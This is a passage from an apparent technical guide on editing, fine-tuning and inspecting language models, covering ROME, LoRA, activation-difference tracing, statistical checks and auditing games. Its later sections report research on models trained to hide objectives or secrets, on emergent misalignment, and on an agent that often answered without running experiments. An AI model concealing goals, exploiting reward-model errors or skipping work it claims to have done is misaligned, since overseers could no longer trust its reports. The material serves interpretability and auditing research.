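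Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject. ROME treats an MLP's second matrix, W, as a store of keys and values. The neuron values at the end of "Eiffel Tower" are the key, k, and the product Wk is the value, which carries what the model recalls about the tower. To attach a new value v* to the key k*, ROME computes

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

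The term v* − Wk* is the difference between what the model should retrieve and what it retrieves now. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and is included to keep the edit from disturbing them. The symbol ᵀ means that a column of numbers is written as a row.

Suppose keys and values have two numbers each, and a value of (1, 0) means Paris while (0, 1) means Rome. The Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0) and the Louvre's is (0.6, 0.8). The original matrix puts both in Paris:

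```
W = | 1   0.5 |     Eiffel Tower: (1, 0)
    | 0   0   |     Louvre:       (1, 0)
```

Moving the tower to Rome requires a change of (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). If the edit ignored C, it would multiply this column by the tower's own key, (1, 0). The tower would move to Rome, but the Louvre's value would become (0.4, 0.6), closer to Rome than to Paris. Calculating C from the two keys gives C⁻¹k* = (1, −0.75). The dot product of this row with the tower's key is 1, and with the Louvre's key it is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the edit affects only the tower:

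```
Ŵ = | 1   0.5 | + | −1    0.75 | = | 0    1.25 |
    | 0   0   |   |  1   −0.75 |   | 1   −0.75 |

Eiffel Tower: (0, 1)     Louvre: (1, 0)
```

The separation is perfect because there are only two keys in two dimensions. A real model has far more keys than dimensions, so ROME can only keep the interference small. Both rows of the added matrix are multiples of (1, −0.75), which is what "rank one" means. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this regularity to identify the edited layer.

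In a real model, ROME gets the key by averaging the neuron values at the subject's last token over 50 short random openings. It then searches for a value that makes "Rome" likely after a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The search also penalises changes to the predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a", so the model should still describe the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

### Paraphrases and realistic questions

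Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each replacing a true fact with a false one. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. ROME succeeded on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was more probable than the false one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 87.9% on paraphrases and 40.4% on similar subjects.

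The edited models also invented details. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, which fits the new field but wasn't part of the edit.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods on questions that the unedited model had answered incorrectly. Earlier evaluations reported success rates of about 96%, but the average was 38.5% when Llama-2-7b-chat had to answer the questions normally. That average includes one method that scored 1.2%. ROME scored 58.5% on the original questions and 41.1% on rephrased ones.

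Much of the gap came from teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct tokens as the model writes. Suppose the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model starts with "Marie". The test replaces "Marie" with "Wilhelm", the model easily continues with "Conrad Röntgen", and it gets credit for two words out of three. The earlier tests also cut off the reply at the length of the correct answer, which hid anything wrong that followed. Yang and colleagues removed these aids one at a time on 3,000 questions for Llama-3-8b:

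| Scoring (each row keeps the changes above it) | ROME | Fine-tuning | WISE, which uses a separate memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tokens supplied, reply cut to length | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.908 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 0.967 | 1.000 | 0.765 |
| A judge model marks the whole answer | 0.954 | 1.000 | 0.700 |
| Reply runs until the model stops | 0.478 | 0.202 | 0.046 |
| Prompt includes task instructions | 0.556 | 0.528 | 0.108 |

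For ROME and fine-tuning, nearly all of the drop appears when the model has to stop by itself. Many edited models gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false, though instructions helped them stop. An edit can therefore change the next few words as intended and still leave the model unable to give a usable answer.

### Implied facts and repeated edits

After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also place the tower in Italy and include it in a list of Rome's landmarks. Researchers call success on such questions portability. The ROME editing method handles the reverse direction poorly by design. Meng and colleagues explain that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

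*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a wide comparison that included portability. A simple retrieval system, which looks up the new fact and gives it to the model as text, did better than every weight-editing method in every condition tested. Putting the fact in the prompt is therefore a better first step for someone who only wants correct answers. ROME's creators meant it as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, and it edits one fact at a time.

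Repeated edits do much more damage. After 1,000 successive edits, Yang and colleagues found that average success had fallen to about 10%, and ROME's to 0.1%. Later edits disrupted earlier ones. With a fine-tuning method, the model answered 40.5% of the edited questions correctly, but the method scored no more than 0.20 out of 1 for keeping unrelated answers unchanged. With GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights, every unrelated answer stayed the same, but the model answered only about 2% of the edited questions correctly. An edit that does nothing would also score perfectly on unrelated answers, so both scores are needed to judge a method.

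Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the damage. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. A change of 0.1 is 1% of a typical reading of 10, but ten times a typical reading of 0.01. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3.1 8B, the largest relative changes were along the directions where activations normally vary least. This makes the explanation plausible but does not establish it, because dividing by a tiny number would produce the same pattern for almost any edit. Ren and colleagues also do not assume that the model uses those directions for anything important.

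Newer methods may withstand more edits. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that its method keeps accuracy near the original level on three short classification tasks as edits accumulate, while the methods compared with it collapse. Results on such tasks are weak evidence about reasoning or long replies. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) reports that its method led the alternatives on Llama 3.1 8B for up to 20 edits, with an overall score of 67.3%, but that its score fell to 59.2% at 40 edits.

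### Location and understanding

ROME edits middle layers because causal tracing pointed to them, and the edits work. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer and how well an edit at that layer worked.

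At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, edits worked slightly worse on facts with stronger tracing effects there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

Averages can hide a mismatch between the layer where tracing locates a fact and the layer where editing it works. Suppose tracing locates 60 facts at layer 6 and another 40 at layer 18, while edits at layer 6 work for all 100. On average, both methods point to layer 6, even though the edits work just as well on the 40 facts that tracing locates at layer 18.

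Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, other measures of success, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these cases, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The result therefore doesn't seem to depend on ROME's high success rate, which was above 96% at every layer tested except the last and so left little variation for tracing to predict.

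They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers. This is possible because every layer adds to the same residual stream. In the Eiffel Tower example, a strong enough signal for "Rome" could outweigh the signal for "Paris", whether it entered before or after the layers that normally supply "Paris".

A successful edit therefore proves that a change at that layer can alter the answer, but not that the original fact was stored there. Causal tracing may still be right about which activations carry the fact, since that is a different question from where an intervention works best. A researcher using editing as evidence for a location should at least make the same edit at other layers. If it works equally well there, its success is not evidence of where the fact was stored.

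### Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning every weight takes a lot of memory, so most small projects use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. LoRA leaves the original matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so the number to train is

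8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536

or about 0.4% of the full matrix. Training also has to store running averages for every number it adjusts, and *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that LoRA needs them only for the adapter. For GPT-3, *LoRA* reports 10,000 times fewer trainable numbers and a threefold saving in graphics memory.

ROME's update has the same form as a rank-1 adapter. In the Eiffel Tower example, B would be the column (−1, 1) and A the row (1, −0.75). ROME calculates A and B from a formula for one fact at one layer, while LoRA learns them from examples, usually for many matrices at once. A user can keep the adapter in a separate file and switch it on or off, which makes it easy to run the same prompt through the model with and without it.

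### Narrow training with broad effects

A small adapter can still change a model's behaviour broadly. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that models became broadly misaligned after Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned them to write insecure code. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the change appeared in answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views, although such a model may still refuse direct harmful requests. Later researchers found this effect, called emergent misalignment, in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, even with a single rank-1 adapter.

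The effect varies across questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations from before the narrow training to partly predict how well-aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also found that training shifted the activations for its own prompts and for the unrelated test questions in similar directions. This fits the idea that the model learns a general shift as well as a rule about the narrow task, but it doesn't prove that the shift causes the behaviour.

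Changing a model's weights can also weaken its safety training, whether or not the user intends it.

### Testing behaviour before and after

The simplest comparison gives both versions the same prompts with the same settings. The user should write the prompts before making the change, and include some that the change should not affect. For the Eiffel Tower edit, a test set could include the following:

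| What it tests | Example | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The edit | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | Rome |
| Paraphrase | To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to | Rome |
| Implied fact | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy |
| Reverse question | Which famous iron tower stands in Rome? | The Eiffel Tower |
| Similar subject | The Louvre is in the city of | Paris |
| General ability | Knowledge tests, arithmetic, long replies | As good as before |
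| Use of evidence | A passage that contradicts an unedited fact | The same choice as before |

The general tests matter because a model can pass all the others and still be badly damaged. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 successive edits with five combinations of model and method. Three of the combinations fell to chance on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, while the edit success rate stayed at 1.00 and unrelated answers seemed intact.

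Even MMLU does not detect every change. In another of Anand's tests, 1,000 edits with a cautiously tuned adapter left a Qwen model's MMLU score the same to four decimal places. Anand then gave the model passages that contradicted facts he had not edited, and measured how strongly it favored its remembered answer over the passage's. The strength of this preference varied 36% less from fact to fact than before the edits, so the model had become less able to distinguish when to rely on its memory and when to rely on the passage.

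Total scores can also hide changes that cancel out. If a model gets 150 of 200 questions right before an edit and 148 after it, two answers may have become wrong, or 22 may have become wrong and 20 right. Comparing the answers question by question shows which happened. If the models sample their replies at random, running the original model twice shows how many answers change without any edit.

A useful control for fine-tuning is a second copy of the model trained on similar data without the property under study. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) compares models trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. It also finds that a method meant to prevent emergent misalignment can fail to do so under certain system prompts, some of which mention neither code nor bad behaviour. A fixed test set that uses only one system prompt could miss this failure.

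### Reading the difference in activations

A behavioural test finds only what its prompts bring out. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for signs of fine-tuning in text that had nothing to do with the training topic. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 ordinary texts, subtracted one set of middle-layer activations from the other, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens:

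δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

Suppose the original activations for two texts are (4, 1) and (−2, 3), and fine-tuning changes them to (4.1, 1.9) and (−2.1, 4.1). The differences are (0.1, 0.9) and (−0.1, 1.1), which average to (0, 1). Averaging cancels the parts that depend on the text and leaves the part that fine-tuning adds every time.

The researchers translated δ into tokens with the logit lens and Patchscopes, and used it to steer the fine-tuned model. The top token was "Culinary" for a Gemma model trained on false facts about baking cakes, and "stocks" for a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. When the Qwen model was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it gave investment tips.

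To test whether these clues help, researchers asked GPT-5 agents to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. The models came from four kinds of narrow training and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some agents received the activation results, while others could only question the models and read their replies. A separate model graded the agents' conclusions from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Prompts it could send to both models | Broad aim identified | Grade of 4 or more |
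|---|---|---|---|
| With activation results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

When Minder and colleagues restored the original model's value along the direction δ, all three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The researchers therefore regard the trace as a kind of overfitting, since a constant bias towards cakes helps only if every training text is about cakes.

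If this explanation is right, more varied training should leave a weaker trace, and it did. Adding 4,000 unrelated texts to 40,000 training texts reduced the trace substantially. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average grade was 2 or lower for every model. Mixing in unrelated texts also made some models, especially the Llama model, learn the false facts less well, which may explain part of the reduction. Broad chat training left little or no trace. A clear trace is therefore good evidence of narrow training, but finding none does not show that two models behave alike.

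### Describing the difference in words

A list of tokens may show the topic of the training but not what the model learned about it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applies natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words, to activation differences. The published NLAs were trained only on single activations from the original models, so the researchers first checked whether the NLAs' descriptions of sums and differences of activations made sense.

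The experiment used analogies such as king − man + woman, which should give "queen". At the most informative token, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. The result also held in cases where the activation for the third word ("woman" in this example) never produced the answer by itself.

The NLAs also had to work on the fine-tuned models. Reconstruction was about as good as before for lightly tuned Qwen and Gemma models, but clearly worse for Llama 3.3 70B. On a Qwen model trained on over 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code, the NLA was no longer usable. A user should therefore measure reconstruction on the fine-tuned model before reading any descriptions.

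In the main test, the researchers compared models trained to conceal a secret word with the original models, using prompts that never mentioned the word. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models, often from tokens before the user's question, so the models did not have to write anything. As a control, they counted how often each word appeared in descriptions of models with other secrets. "Book" appeared for nearly all of them, so its appearance in the description of the model trained to conceal it is weak evidence. Most other words appeared mainly in descriptions of the models trained to conceal them.

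The NLAs did less well on three Qwen models with emergent misalignment. Agents using them earned an average grade of 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for Minder and colleagues' method, 3.18 for an activation oracle, and 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. Most NLA descriptions began with the style of the text, such as a blog article with financial advice, and the agents mistook the style for the main finding. With only three models tested, the order of the three activation methods could easily change. The oracle scored highest on one model and below the NLA on another.

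Further training on activation differences helped one NLA much more than the other. For Qwen models with secret words that the NLA had not seen in training, the share of descriptions naming the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. For Gemma, it rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and the NLA still did not find the words it had almost never found before.

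## Checking a finding before relying on it

Comparing two versions of a model, browsing features and trying out steering vectors all involve looking in many places for a striking result. A large enough search will usually turn one up by chance, even when there is no real effect.

### Findings that come from searching

Suppose a user wants a feature that is more active when the model is about to answer a question wrongly. They test all 16,000 features in a dictionary and keep those with a p-value below 0.01. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the feature has nothing to do with wrong answers, so each unrelated feature has a 1% chance of passing. If all of them are unrelated, the expected number of hits is

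16,000 × 0.01 = 160

Each of the 160 has a page with a label and example texts, and a few labels, such as "doubt" or "corrections", will probably seem to fit. Repeating the search at 28 layers and three token positions raises the expected number to about 13,400. Trying other prompts or definitions of a wrong answer raises it further, and people easily forget these attempts when they describe the result.

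Features that are rarely active produce fewer false hits than this. With 20 wrong and 20 right answers, a feature that is active on fewer than seven of the 40 questions can't reach a p-value of 0.01, even if the model got all of those questions wrong.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 16,000 features, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.000003, which keeps the chance of even one false hit at 5% or less but misses many weaker effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false hits. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and keeps the first k, where k is the largest number for which

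kth p-value ≤ 0.05 × k / 16,000

For k = 40, the limit is 0.000125. About 16,000 × 0.000125 = 2 features would fall below it by chance alone, which is 5% of the 40.

Instead of calculating corrections, a user can retest the hits on new prompts. Of 160 false hits, only one or two should pass the same 1% test again.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, since many of its methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

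The paper's simplest example uses a copy of BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in the model's activations correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative, at p-values below 0.05. A probe trained on the same activations also did better than guessing. Correcting for multiple tests should remove the correlations, but it doesn't address the probe's result.

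The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on many randomised copies of the model and see how often they do as well as the real one:

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of copies)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 it is about 0.01. The researchers applied this test to three probing tasks, using 100 randomised copies each time:

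| Task | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Every layer much better | No layer reliably better |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Better | Only the middle layers reliably better |
| Location of named places, Pythia-160M | Much better, even at the embeddings | Final layers reliably better |

The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment. The researchers averaged the activations over each text, and even in a random network that average depends on which words the text contains. The probe could therefore have worked much like a word count. In the third task, the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings of the place names already explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, while the trained layers improved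 it slightly. If the researchers had probed only a late layer, they would have credited the layers with information that was mostly in the embeddings already.

These comparisons don't require retraining, and some take very little compute. A user can shuffle the labels, randomise a few layers, or rotate the activations at random. The choice depends on the claim. A rotation mixes up individual neurons but preserves all the information, so it is a good test of a claim about one neuron. It is useless for testing a linear probe, because the probe would do equally well on the rotated activations.

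The paper acknowledges that beating a random model is a weak test. Several explanations can pass it and still contradict each other. Suppose two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 if either component is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with only B. To tell them apart, the user can set the input to 0 and force A to 1. The model now outputs 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0, so that circuit is incomplete. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. When the evidence can't separate them, the researchers recommend reporting all the explanations that fit.

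Researchers can skip these tests while they are exploring and collecting ideas, but they need them before claiming that one of the ideas is true.

### A procedure, applied to one finding

The following steps work with any of the methods for inspecting or changing a model:

1. Write down the prediction, including the layer, the measure and the result that would count against it.
2. Test it on new prompts.
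3. Try to get the same result from a trivial explanation, such as word counts.
4. Repeat the analysis on untrained copies of the model and with another random seed.
5. Test the claim with a second method.
6. Report every attempt, including the failures.

Suppose a user believes that a small chat model has an internal signal that it is about to answer wrongly. They fit a probe at each combination of 28 layers and four token positions, using 200 questions, half of which the model answered wrongly, and test the probes on another 100. The best of the 112 probes reads the last token of the prompt at layer 16 and scores 74%. One probe guessing at random would average 50%, but the best of 112 would score around 62%, so 74% is less impressive than it looks.

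The user now predicts in writing that a probe at layer 16 will classify at least 65% of 400 new questions correctly and will be more accurate than a classifier given only the words of the question. As before, the model answers half of the questions wrongly.

The probe gets 280 of the new questions right, or 70%. Some drop from its 74% on the first test was likely, because the user had picked the probe that did best on that test.

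The word classifier, which counts the words in each question, gets 252 right, or 63%. The model often gets questions containing "population" or "year" wrong, so a classifier can match much of the probe's success without access to the model's activations. The probe is right and the word classifier wrong on 68 questions, and the reverse is true on 40. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the probe uses some information beyond word counts.

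The probe might be detecting only that some questions are hard. To test this, the user has it predict which of a different model's answers to the same questions are wrong. It is correct 68% of the time, so it is probably detecting mostly the difficulty of the question rather than a sign that this particular model lacks the answer.

The narrower claim about difficulty still needs testing. The user randomises the layers of 20 copies of the model, keeps the embeddings, and fits a new probe to each, with the labels still taken from the trained model's answers. These probes score between 57% and 66%, all below the trained model's 70%, so the p-value is 1/21 (0.048), the lowest possible with 20 copies. Choosing the training questions with five other random seeds gives scores of 67% to 71% on the trained model, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky selection.

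The user then tries a second method, steering. They add the average difference between activations before wrong and right answers to the model's activations. If the model uses this information, it should say "I don't know" more often. The rate rises from 12% to 15%, but random vectors of the same length produce rates between 9% and 17%, so the prediction has failed. This doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, because the vector or its strength may have been badly chosen.

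The user's report should include all 112 original probes, the result with the second model, and the failed steering test. The user can claim that activations at layer 16 contain information about how hard a question is, beyond what word counts reveal, but not that the model knows it is about to be wrong.

### What people conclude from the displays

People may trust an AI system more after reading an explanation of it, even when the explanation is unfaithful, according to earlier research cited in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026). Little research has tested how non-experts use displays of a language model's internals. The same three researchers, at the MIT Media Lab, have run two controlled studies on this.

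In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. About half saw a circular chart of traits such as empathy and sycophancy, calculated from the model's activations with persona vectors. The others saw only definitions of the traits. Participants rated the chart's helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 on average, but it made no detectable difference to how often they revised their instructions, what kind of chatbot they ended up with, or how well they thought they could predict unintended behaviour.

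The group with the chart reported more trust in the chatbot than the group without it (5.60 versus 5.13 out of 7, p = 0.042). This was the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons with a p-value below 0.05, and ten independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 40% of the time. The group with the chart had also reported somewhat more trust before seeing it, and the change in trust did not differ reliably between the groups. These results are weak evidence that the chart increased trust. An increase would be a concern because people's predictions did not measurably improve.

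The second study had 246 participants, who each chatted for ten minutes with two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one a helpful assistant and the other a role-player. Nobody saw a chart in the first session. In the second, one group again saw none, another saw a fixed chart based on the chatbot's instructions, and a third saw a chart that changed after every message. Afterwards, people rated the chatbot on six traits.

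People who saw either chart gave ratings modestly closer to the scores calculated from the activations (an effect of 0.36 standard deviations), and the changing chart helped more than the fixed one. Only the people without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot.

However, the study counted a rating as accurate if it matched the scores shown on the changing chart. Someone could do well by remembering the chart, even if the chart was wrong about the chatbot. Karny and colleagues dispute this because people had to judge the whole conversation rather than copy one reading. That makes the task harder, but the scores still aren't a separate measure of the chatbot's behaviour.

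One participant ignored the chart, read the replies, and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. The replies seemed supportive, but the internal score was negative on every turn, so the study counted the rating as a large error. The score may have reflected something the text did not show, or it may have been wrong. The researchers had checked the scores against instructions written to produce different levels of each trait, and three people had checked a sample of those instructions. Independent ratings of the actual replies would help settle which explanation is right. The researchers also say replications would benefit from registering predictions in advance.

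In October 2026, Neuronpedia announced Drift Calibrator, a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab that is probably based on this interface. Neither study tested whether beginners can correctly interpret a lens, a feature page or an attribution graph.

### AI agents as analysts

A beginner may leave the analysis to an AI agent, which can write code, run it and explain the results. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, using 84 small transformers. The models came from short programs, so the researchers knew what each of the 163 components did. In one model, an MLP detects the letter "x" and an attention head uses that signal to compute what fraction of the letters so far are "x".

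The components that mattered had already been identified, and the agents had to work out what each one did. They followed a fixed procedure of observing a component, proposing a role for it and testing the proposal with an intervention, with up to three proposals per component. They then chose one of five general roles, wrote a description of the component, and inferred the task of the whole model.

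| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct general role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

An agent that always chose the most common role would score 44%, so the first row is less impressive than it seems. The descriptions are a better test, and even the best agents often got them only partly right.

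The three stronger agents nearly always proposed roles that fitted their observations, and more of the problems came in testing. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but nearly half of its code failed. Common errors included arrays of the wrong shape, misuse of library functions and positions shifted by the start-of-text marker. Some experiments ran but did not test the whole claim. For example, one agent proposed that a component detected spam by combining information from earlier words. The agent planned to disable part of the component and see if performance dropped, which could not show whether any information came from earlier words.

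Without the fixed procedure, the agents may not run an experiment. When Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding assistant, it intervened on the model in only 15. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it guessed from the examples without loading the model. It still identified the task as often as the agent that followed the procedure, about 77% of the time, so a correct answer is not evidence that the agent ran an experiment.

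Results on small models may not carry over to larger ones. Gemini wrote the best descriptions of the small models, but it did worst on Llama 3 8B. The three models described ten components that Llama 3 8B uses, or appears to use, to add three numbers. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini often treated a suggestive logit-lens reading as proof that a component affected the answer. This comparison covers only one circuit, so it is weak evidence of which model is better in general.

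A person who can't read the code can still check a good deal of the work:

- Ask for a spreadsheet with every prompt and the model's output before and after the change. Read some rows and recalculate the average.
- Have the agent run a case with a known answer, such as the 2.738-logit lead for "Mary" in GPT-2 small.
- Ask for a run in which the intervention changes nothing. The output should stay the same.
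- Split the explanation into separate claims and ask which result would have disproved each one.
- Ask for the full log, and count the experiments that failed or never ran.
- Give the written prediction to a second agent in a new session, without the first agent's code or results.

*J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* checked a rewritten version of the lens code against two known answers. Such checks can catch code that measures the wrong thing, but the known answers must come from outside the agent's report. An agent that never loaded the model can also write a convincing log, so the user should rerun the saved script and see whether it produces the same spreadsheet.

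## Looking for planted behaviour in test models

Researchers can check an agent's explanation of a small transformer built from a known program against that program. If a verbaliser suggests that an ordinary language model has a hidden motive, they have no known answer to check it against. To create one, they train a behaviour or a secret into a model, usually train the model not to admit it, and then ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. They call the trained model a model organism and the exercise an auditing game.

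The researchers know what behaviour they trained into the model, but not how its weights produce it. An auditing game can therefore show that a tool helps people find planted behaviour, but it can't confirm a detailed account of the mechanism.

### The hidden-objective audit

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe its training. It first learned from documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models (the models that score replies during training). These ranged from harmless ones, such as liking chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

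To win, an auditor has to find the common cause of the model's behaviours, which is that the model exploits what it believes are known errors in reward models. Noticing a single behaviour, such as adding chocolate to an omelette recipe, is not enough. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) puts the effort at tens of researcher-hours.

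Those wins depended on access to the training data. Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with language-model agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the test model, but failed with one whose training data left out the Oxford documents. The first SAE may have helped mainly by letting the agents search for incriminating documents.

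Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and an SAE on general text only. Their auditor was an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the original game. It could talk to the test model and use different combinations of tools. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions of the reply, some of which referred to the behaviour as a known reward-model bias.

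The gap is large, but two of the researchers' choices helped the NLA. They placed it at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained two thirds of the way through the model often named individual biases but never mentioned reward models, so an auditor who picked that layer would have missed the common cause. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. The change was reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it favours tools of this kind.

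Most runs with the NLA still failed. If each run has a 12% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

but about nine of the ten reports would miss the cause. With an ordinary model, the user could not tell which report to believe.

Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the Oxford documents, often found them almost immediately, and the NLA did not improve their results. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse because they assumed the problem had started there. The NLA did help these agents.

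Outsiders can't rerun this audit because the weights of Claude Haiku 3.5 are private. The other two main studies used open models.

### Secrets that a model denies knowing

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained and released three kinds of secret-keeping model. Other researchers have since used two of them, the secret-word and user-gender models, to test verbalisers and lie detectors.

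| What the model hides | Built on | Auditor's task |
|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "moon", that it hints at but never writes | Gemma 2 9B | Name the word in one guess |
| The user's gender, which shapes its advice | Gemma 2 9B | Choose between two answers |
| An instruction written in Base64, a way of encoding text, which it follows without revealing | Llama 3.3 70B | Describe the instruction in five guesses |

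The auditors were small language models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. They received one prompt and reply at a time, along with the output of one tool.

On ordinary prompts, where the reply itself contains clues, readings from the logit lens and from SAEs raised the auditors' success in most cases. The same readings from the original models, before the secret training, did not help and sometimes misled the auditors, except with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. So the improvement came from what the secret training had added, not just from having more text to read.

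When the prompt asked for the secret directly, talking to the model worked better than reading its activations. In one method, prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. Another method makes the model write the user's next message, since it has learned to keep secrets only when writing as the assistant. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and encoded-instruction models. Lens and SAE readings also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, in which case the activations may not contain it. Reading activations therefore works better while the model is giving a hint than while it is refusing.

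Almost no method revealed the secret words when the researchers asked for them directly. Prefilling worked better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language, because training had mainly suppressed the English token.

Researchers call prefilling a black-box method because it doesn't use activations, but it requires control over the exact text the model receives. Many chat websites don't give users that control. Anyone who has downloaded the model can prefill its response with a few lines of code.

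### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each one in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained each model to resist confessing, again in two ways. The milder training used only replies that hid the behaviour, while the stricter training also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

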